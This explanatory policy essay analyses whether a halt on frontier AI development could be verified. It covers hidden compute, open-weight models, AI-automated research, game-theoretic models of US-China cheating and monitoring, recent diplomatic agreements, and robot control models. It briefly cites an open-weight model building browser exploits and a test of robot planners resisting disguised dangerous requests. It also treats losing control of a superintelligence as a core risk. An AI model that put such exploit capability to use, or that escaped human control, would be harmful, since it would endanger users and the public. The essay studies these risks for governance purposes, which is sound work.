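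Five more mechanisms deal with declared chips. Reviewing training code is probably the most valuable of these. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a big cluster to exploit it, and reviewers there would see the undeclared method. The remaining three mechanisms are meant to keep algorithms, data and models capable of AI research from people who might misuse them.

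Scher considers whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements straightforward to introduce, although the statements would not stop a competent cheat. Checks on what chips are doing still need a great deal of development. He warns that some of the 28 measures might prove undesirable but does not say which. His main worry is that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, a risk he thinks is small for whistleblowing. Sting operations and screening everything people ask an AI model look worst by that standard. Polygraphs are also a poor choice, because scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool.

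### Small experiments

Much useful research needs little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone keep sixteen without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

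The usual reply is that experiments relevant to the frontier still need many chips, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and some that fail in small tests work in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. Nobody could discover the larger saving from the small test alone. The few inventions that mattered most seem to have been ones whose gains grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measures at the scale of 2023's models (in logarithmic terms) to the switch to the Transformer. A hidden laboratory with eight chips could therefore have plenty of ideas without knowing which to pursue.

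This reply is weaker under the treaty than at today's frontier. If the treaty capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheater would only need ideas that worked at that scale. Sixteen H100s could test such an idea at a hundredth of that scale in about two weeks. The evidence for the reply is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated beyond that.

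### Ideas that travel

Researchers publish their methods and take them along when they change jobs. Barnett points out that frontier companies are still publishing work on training across many sites, which would make a cap on compute easier to evade. Governments could require review before publication. The United States already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them. But Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure, and researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

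A halt could be useful even if ideas kept spreading. If the leading companies stopped producing new methods, everyone else could still catch up with what those companies knew on the day the halt began, but after that they would have to make their own discoveries. Weaker developers would probably keep improving for a year or two after an effective ban, which would not prove that anyone was cheating.

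### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Some can already do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

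A halt could not withdraw open-weight models that have already been downloaded, and people who have copies could go on improving them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. The newer ones were still more capable, and they improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole. Most of this improvement presumably came from post-training, which needs less computing than training a base model. Someone with sixteen hidden H100s could reach the treaty's limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, on a downloaded model in about five months.

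A halt therefore cannot remove the capabilities of already published models. Developers keep releasing stronger ones, so if a government waits a year to act, models close to today's frontier will probably run on home computers by then. A halt would still prevent the release of anything much stronger, which is most of what its supporters want.

### Academic freedom and safety research

A ban on research restricts what people may investigate and publish, so American courts would be much more sceptical of it than of a limit on chips. Universities accept advance review of some research, such as experiments on human subjects, but ethics committees are slow and rarely forbid a whole line of inquiry.

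Safety research would be hard to exempt from a ban because it shares many methods with the work the ban would cover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped make models follow instructions and also made them far more useful to customers. Banning such work could defeat the purpose of a halt, since in Gan's model the danger from existing AI systems falls only as safety knowledge grows. But a general exemption for safety would allow too much, since any company could describe its work as safety research.

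Scher's advance registration of research plans would help a little, because a laboratory that did something quite different from its plan would have no innocent explanation. Forbidding specific kinds of experiment, as the geneticists did in 1974, instead of everything that might make AI more capable would also help. A list would miss some dangerous work, but researchers would know what was forbidden.

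### When AI does the research

Many of these checks assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* METR's guess that perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress is due to AI.

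Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real research is messier than a benchmark. He calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate by a factor of 33 the length of tasks that OpenAI's models can complete inside the company at an 80 per cent success rate. Even so, OpenAI reported that in October its agents finished 46 per cent of the two- to four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, twice the share in March.

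If AI took over most of the research, progress might feed on itself without any new chips. Tadepalli works out two conditions for this. AI must take over the tasks that people still do quickly enough, and each doubling of research effort must at least double the work that AI can do on a given chip. He estimates the second from the growth rates of efficiency and of research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07,

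which is barely above the threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. He does not offer this as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, which a halt would restrict. Still, it gives governments little reason to assume that a cap on chips alone would hold.

Scher thinks automation could make it easier or harder to check compliance with a halt. AI systems that work on monitored chips leave a record of everything they read and write, and few people would object to inspectors reading it. But a secret project that used AI would no longer need to recruit rare experts, any of whom might reveal it, and would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

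It seems to follow, though Scher does not say so, that automation would make declared companies easier to check and secret government projects harder. It would also weaken the methods that are ready now, because whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements depend on people who know what is going on. Methods that would work on AI systems that do research, such as screening their output or letting chips run only approved models, are among those that still need development. Scher suggests that governments could prevent the problem by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data. That limit would not affect the models that already write code and run experiments, some of which anyone can download.

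## Would the United States and China both hold back?

Inspections are of little use unless both governments want a halt. Many people doubt that they do, because they think the United States and China are in a race. In their view, each country should carry on whatever the other does, either to avoid falling behind or to take the lead if the other stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of this argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute gave the example of Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

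Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by advancing in secret while the other stops, and worst when the roles are reversed. Unless something deters cheating, both race, even though both would prefer a mutual halt.

The argument assumes that winning the race would benefit the winner. A country that wins and then loses control of its machine has gained nothing, so a government that took this danger seriously enough might stop even if it could cheat without being caught.

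### How frightened would they have to be?

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate this. (Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.) Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap, which is how far the leading country is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything;
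- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, C, compared with the benefit of winning safely;
- the uncertainty, σ, about what it takes to build one.

In this model, each government either races or pauses. Racing makes a country more likely to come first, but a country that races and comes first has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. That figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which at least 38 per cent put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10 per cent or more. A country that pauses avoids the risk and may still come first eventually, so a pause here is closer to a long delay than to a permanent ban.

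Let P be a country's chance of coming first when both countries make the same choice, and let B = 0.15 ÷ σ be the boost it gets from racing alone. If its rival pauses, the country does better to pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

These thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

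| Leader's chance of coming first | Preemption: both race | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: only the leader pauses | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

On this scale a safe defeat counts as 0 and a safe victory as 1, so a harm of 1.6 means that losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. At that level, a mutual halt between equal rivals is in each country's interest if each trusts the other to stop. Above 8.9, each would stop even if the other raced. Most people would surely put the harm of human extinction well above that.

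Smaller prizes make a halt easier. If the prize, W, is 0.7, equal rivals can halt together once the cost exceeds 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because neither side can be confident of winning a race. When one country is far ahead, the country behind is more likely to race, since taking a risk is its only real chance of coming first.

Governments may race anyway because they don't believe the risk is 15 per cent. The formulas also assume that racing increases speed only in proportion to the risk. If a government expected the same gain in speed at a risk of 1 per cent, it would join an equal rival in halting only if it thought losing control was at least 38 times as bad as victory was good. An official who thinks the engineers can control the risk will therefore keep racing, even if he fears extinction.

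Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid. They cite polls, petitions, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed the following month. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats each country as a single rational actor, although an American president has to think about the next election.

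### What would deter a cheat?

There are no inspectors in that model. Gan adds them and asks how much inspection two rivals would need, and whether they would pay for it. The same four results are possible, with these values for each country:

| | Rival halts | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country halts | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan gets these numbers by valuing survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4. The two countries share control equally unless only one of them advances. Developing the technology costs 0.8 and halting costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both halt, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. This gives:

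- cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Cheating beats cooperation by 0.7, so without inspections both countries would race.

Now suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If they discover it within the response window of w months, the honest country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw), so cheating is worth on average

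1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

Cooperation is at least as good when this comes to no more than 2.5, which requires

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w.

If inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheat, the least monitoring that deters cheating is about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. Inspectors would then catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time, but this is enough because a cheat loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not.

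A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, each country spends 27 × m on monitoring, so it would have to spend about 5.2, far more than the halt is worth to it.

The most each country would pay is the difference between a halt and a race, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. It will therefore accept monitoring only up to

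m = 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556.

The least monitoring that would deter cheating equals the most that either government would buy when 0.383 ÷ w = 0.0556, which means the window, w, is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and both governments would rather race.

### Why the agreement weakens with time

In Gan's main example, the trailing country is six months behind when the halt begins. If it cheated at once, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. It would need that long because 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and it has less left to learn as it catches up.

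While both countries comply with a halt, the gap in capability between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research speed only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and takes less time to catch up.

| Month of the halt | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of the halt after paying for it |
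|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring that the halt needs. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country has enough reason to stay in the agreement.

In this example, only growth in computing power shortens the window. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would fail after month 10.9. If governments also stopped chip production, the window would stop shrinking, so a halt that covered chip factories as well as training should be easier to maintain. It would also be much harder to get adopted, because it would hurt Nvidia's business.

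### Cheaper monitoring and closer rivals

In the example, cooperation would last until month 18.9 of the three-year halt. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A slow response to an alarm would also shorten cooperation. If a government needed a month to restart its programme, cooperation would end at month 14.8, and if it needed two months, at month 10.9. If both countries also promised the same amount of safety research, and could verify it, the halt would become more valuable and would last until month 25.5.

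Rivals find it harder to trust each other when they are closely matched. If the trailing country were six months behind but had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would agree to a moratorium at the original price of monitoring, but at half that price they could at least begin one.

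If two countries have equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the one that cheats ahead, so an agreement between them works only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement would last until month 12.4 if a country that cheated needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it could never start if six months were enough.

These dates are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The general result, that more chips shorten the window, is much more reliable than the specific date of month 18.9.

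The result depends heavily on the assumed risks. Gan's wider scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent in a three-year halt, instead of the 40 and 10 per cent used above. A government that discovered a breakout would then rather let the cheating country win than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The cheating country knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. By month 6.1, safety research has made a race survivable enough that the threat to join one is believable, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the halt is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

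This complicates the argument by Roussel and colleagues that more fear always helps. In their model, a sufficiently frightened country stops development regardless of what its rival does, whereas Gan assumes that a country still benefits from cheating if it isn't caught. Which assumption holds depends on whether leaders think they could build superintelligence alone and survive. If they do, fear of a race may make them less willing to punish cheating.

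### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal called Plan A. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power and train models only in audited clusters. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and researchers would work openly.

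Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Plan A might still last, because its six years of preparation would give inspectors time to practise and make their work cheaper. But it would halt development at a much more dangerous point. In Gan's model, research goes ten times as fast with AI at the level of top experts as with AI that can only automate programming, so a secret programme would presumably need much less than 12 months to catch up.

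The starting date may be a bigger problem, since 2029 is far too late for anyone who shares Amodei's fears.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The actual agreements are far more modest. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the next day that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not settle on a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI".

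Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

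Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence but not what the word meant.

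Neither government has promised to stop or slow anything. The incident channel relies on each country to report its own accidents, so it would not reveal a breakout. It could, however, stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Exchanging test methods is a small step towards the shared safety research that prolongs cooperation in Gan's model. Small agreements sometimes precede larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban that August, but they had already been negotiating over tests for about five years.

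In public, China now sounds more interested in restraint than the United States does. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

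EconoTimes also reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control. China had already signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

These statements are some evidence that China's leaders take the danger seriously, or at least want to appear to, but weaker evidence that China would accept inspectors. A country that is behind has reason to want the country ahead to slow down, and it can talk about safety without giving anything up. An American proposal that included real inspections would be a better test, but the United States has not made one.

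### Chips as a bargaining tool

Export controls are the most obvious thing the United States could trade for a Chinese promise to halt, but its policy on them has been inconsistent. The government loosened them to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, then tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test the détente. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the leaders left unresolved.

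By keeping China short of chips, the controls lengthen the time a secret Chinese programme would need to catch up, which makes an agreement to halt easier to enforce. But they also make an agreement less attractive to China, which would be promising to stay behind. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for much the same reason. In Gan's example, if the leader can expect 60 per cent of control over the technology instead of half, the other country gains so little from cooperating that the agreement fails after month 2.9 instead of month 18.9.

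The United States could offer to relax its export controls in stages as China accepted inspections. Chips sold for use in monitored data centres would be less dangerous than smuggled ones, and their owners would have less reason to hide them. But once China had enough chips to match the United States, there would be much less time to respond to a violation. Negotiators would have to decide how much equality was safe, and the United States might reasonably sell China access to computing power in a neutral country rather than the chips themselves.

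According to Geo News, Amodei would instead use the controls to give companies outside China room to slow down. He favours stricter controls and better protection against Chinese laboratories' misuse of Western technology. Gan's model gives this idea some support. In the model, a leader that stops alone can stay ahead for 12 months, and if it spends that time on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A mutual halt of the same length reduces it to 27 per cent. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the leader's safe pause by 1.4 months. Halving the rate at which ideas leak to the rival extends it by 3.2 months, so protecting research may help more than withholding chips.

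All of this assumes that the first country to finish its programme somehow ends the danger from all the others. If the rival also finishes, a 12-month American pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 94 per cent. A pause by one country can allow time to negotiate, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement.

China's support for open-weight models also makes an agreement harder. Geo News reports that large American companies prefer closed models, and that China is wary of any American attempt to impose rules. Free models give Chinese companies customers and influence in countries that cannot build their own, and a halt would end the supply of better ones. A treaty that restricted publication might protect American business, and Beijing would see it as an attempt to do so. However, open models would help negotiators agree on a starting point, because they let outsiders see roughly what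 China's best companies can do.

### Is there really a race?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think people have exaggerated the race. (Dung also co-wrote the game-theory paper with Roussel and colleagues.) They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they take the American decision to sell H200 chips to China as a sign that even Washington has not consistently tried to win. They argue that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies have an interest in the story because it is a good argument against regulating them.

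Alibaba's plans are evidence on the other side, although one company's ambition is not a national programme. China's government is also spending heavily on AI for factories and robots, and chips bought for that purpose could later be used to train a frontier model. The November restrictions weaken the point about the H200. A government can worry that a rival could start racing even if it doesn't believe the rival is racing now.

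Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. They warn that the United States could lose the race, that it could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of the machines. War could start over Taiwan and its chip factories, or because one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, then use part of it to work on safety and negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China not attacking first and on the American government caring enough about safety to slow down while it is ahead. The second assumption looks especially doubtful, because after years of racing hard, a country will have companies, generals and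 voters who expect it to finish the race.

If the race is overstated, a halt is easier to adopt than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, because China would be giving up less. Rendall and colleagues are still cautious about a moratorium because they doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They have more hope for joint safety research, which could succeed even if negotiations on a halt failed.

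### Would China cheat?

Many American opponents of a halt expect China to sign and then carry on in secret. They have some grounds for this. China's government can keep a project out of the newspapers more easily than the American government can, potential whistleblowers face harsher punishment, and smugglers have already brought in large numbers of chips whose location American officials do not know. There is also a precedent in the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly continued its weapons programme.

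Chinese officials could make a similar case against the United States. It has more chips, so if it broke a moratorium, it would probably succeed faster than China would. It left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and a new president could abandon an AI agreement just as easily. During the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos carried out secret experiments that it decided not to count as nuclear tests.

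In Gan's game, both countries would gain by cheating if nobody caught them, so the agreement depends on each expecting its cheating to be discovered in time for the other to respond, rather than on either being honest. Someone who is sure that China would cheat should therefore want better inspections and a faster response, and should reject an agreement that lacks them. The suspicion is a stronger objection when it concerns small hidden sites, which inspectors may miss, than when it concerns a secret project with 100,000 chips.

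China's leaders would also be less likely to cheat if they believed that a superintelligence could escape human control, because they would see a secret programme as a danger to themselves as well. If they thought their engineers could control it, they would be tempted, and so would an American president who thought the same.

### What third countries could do

Most countries have no chance of winning a race but would suffer from a catastrophe, so they would benefit more from a halt than either leading power would. Some of them, namely the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, could together cut off much of the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which both powers need. But so far the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales to China under American pressure, and Taiwan, which relies on American protection, seems very unlikely to refuse to supply the United States. These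 countries are more likely to help enforce an agreement between the two powers than to impose one.

Neutral countries could make inspections more acceptable by supplying staff whom both sides trust, or land for a data centre where computers check each side's records. Sweden did something similar during the Cold War, when it stayed out of both alliances and ran a seismic observatory that could detect nuclear tests by either side. Governments that want this role could start training inspectors now. In May 2024, a group of countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, which already employ some people suited to this work.

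Third countries could also ruin a halt. France tested its first nuclear bombs during the 1958 moratorium, and a country could do similar damage by offering chips and electricity to AI companies fleeing American and Chinese rules. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, though probably few of them had the computing power for frontier training. Roussel and colleagues expect a halt to become harder as more countries gain serious capability. The United States and China therefore have a reason to agree while they are still the only two countries with that capability. They also have a reason to offer other countries access to existing models in return for not hosting large computing clusters or for opening them to inspectors.

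## Can robots be halted as computers might be?

Robots would be harder to halt than large-scale computing. A halt on computing could start with a few chip factories and a list of big data centres, but no such list exists for robots. Workshops in dozens of countries can build simple robots from ordinary parts, and once somebody has trained a control model, a robot can run it on a computer smaller than a paperback.

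### Inside an advanced robot

An advanced robot consists of motors, sensors, an onboard computer and a control model that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A humanoid has roughly 30 motorised joints, not counting its hands, which can be as complicated as the rest of the body. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways, on Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texan company Apptronik.

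In most robot joints the motor spins fast but weakly, so a set of gears called a reducer lowers the speed and raises the turning force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 reduces 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiplies the turning force by nearly 100. A sensor measures the joint's angle, and a controller corrects the motor's current, often more than a thousand times a second.

Some of these parts do come from only a few suppliers. Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, long made most of the precision reducers in industrial robots, though Chinese rivals now sell cheaper ones. The strongest small motors need rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine tenths of those magnets. When China began to require export licences for some of them in April 2025, Elon Musk said a magnet shortage was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

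Rare-earth magnets are a chokepoint in the robot supply chain, but only China could cut off the supply, and China installs more than half of the world's new factory robots. Doing so would also disrupt production of electric cars, wind turbines and headphones, which use the same magnets. Robot makers could switch to heavier motors that need no rare earths.

AI chips are a better target than robot parts, because hardly anyone needs ten thousand of them for anything but AI. Robot makers buy batteries, bearings and cameras that carmakers and phone makers also buy, and can usually find another supplier. Officials would also have many more companies to watch. In November 2025, China's economic planning agency counted more than 150 makers of humanoid robots in China alone.

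The onboard computer is the part of a robot most similar to a frontier AI developer's equipment. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale for humanoids in August 2025, does 8-bit calculations at about a quarter of the speed of an H100. A warehouse with just over 60 such robots would therefore hold more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows outside a monitored site. Inspectors could probably ignore the warehouse, since chips that communicate wirelessly are nearly useless for training a large model.

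Many drones need much less computing power than humanoids. Nvidia sells a small robot computer for $249, and a phone's processor can recognise a vehicle in a video. If governments stopped the production of advanced chips, humanoid makers would eventually run short of new computers, but drone makers could continue with older chips, which many more factories can produce.

### The models that now control robots

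Google DeepMind splits control of a robot between two models. As SiliconANGLE explains, a planning model breaks a request in ordinary language into steps, and a vision-language-action model turns the steps into motor commands. The version released in July 2026 can make a humanoid walk, crouch and balance while it handles objects, and can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

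Google DeepMind released the next version on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. In trials on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 robots used it to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but Google did not disclose how many attempts they made, how long they worked or whether they kept up with the line, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

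If the 96 per cent refers to single brackets, a robot that packed kits of 20 would get a whole kit right only

0.96²⁰ ≈ 44 per cent

of the time, and someone would have to check them all. Results on other tasks were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts and took a hanging mug down to a table in 75 per cent. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 per cent, though the previous model had never managed it.

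### Would a halt on training stop them?

A modest control model takes surprisingly little computing to train. For *OpenVLA* (2024), Moo Jin Kim and colleagues started from an existing open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it further on 970,000 recordings of robots at work, using 64 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 14 days. If the chips worked at 40 per cent of their capacity, the total was

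64 chips × 1.2 million seconds × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 10²² FLOP.

The draft treaty would allow ten times as much computation for further training of an existing model, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do the work in about two weeks. The finished model runs on a single gaming graphics card.

OpenVLA is much weaker than Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a halt would slow the best systems more because their planning models improve along with general AI. 凤凰网 describes a Google test that uses hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as innocent ones. The planner from July resisted 82 per cent of them, while Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model, resisted 99.5 per cent. A training halt just before Argon would have left robots with the July planner.

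Dexterity depends more on recordings of robots, or of people steering them. The internet contains few of these, so companies are collecting them slowly, and a cap on computing would not stop them. Adapting a model to one job is quick. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of post-training improved the model significantly and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real Mercedes line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报.

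A training halt would therefore mostly delay robots that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and work out what to do. It would affect machines with one narrow task, such as sorting brackets or flying into a tank, much less, and it would not affect the many factory arms that repeat movements an engineer programmed.

### Heyns's moratorium

People have tried for longer to stop autonomous weapons than any other kind of advanced robot. In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked governments to pause. He warned in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) that good intentions would not last, pointing out that armed forces had ruled out attacking with aeroplanes and drones when they first used them for surveillance, but did so once they saw an advantage.

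According to Stop Killer Robots (2013), a coalition of campaign groups, Heyns wanted each country to suspend at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until governments had agreed on a framework for them. The list does not include research. Heyns regarded the freedom of science as a powerful reason not to regulate it, although he also feared that small advances would add up to something dangerous before anyone noticed.

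Heyns told reporters that "trying to stop technology is a bit like trying to stop time itself", according to the Associated Press' *UN expert urges moratorium on ‘killer robots’* (2013). The sceptics would agree, but Heyns took it as a reason to hurry. No major military power declared a moratorium.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, governments first discussed lethal autonomous robots in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the matter. The convention is a treaty with protocols on particular weapons, including a ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision.

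Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before a formal group took over, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the member states asked the group to write elements of a possible agreement without deciding what sort of agreement it would be. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the first time the group had three years for a task.

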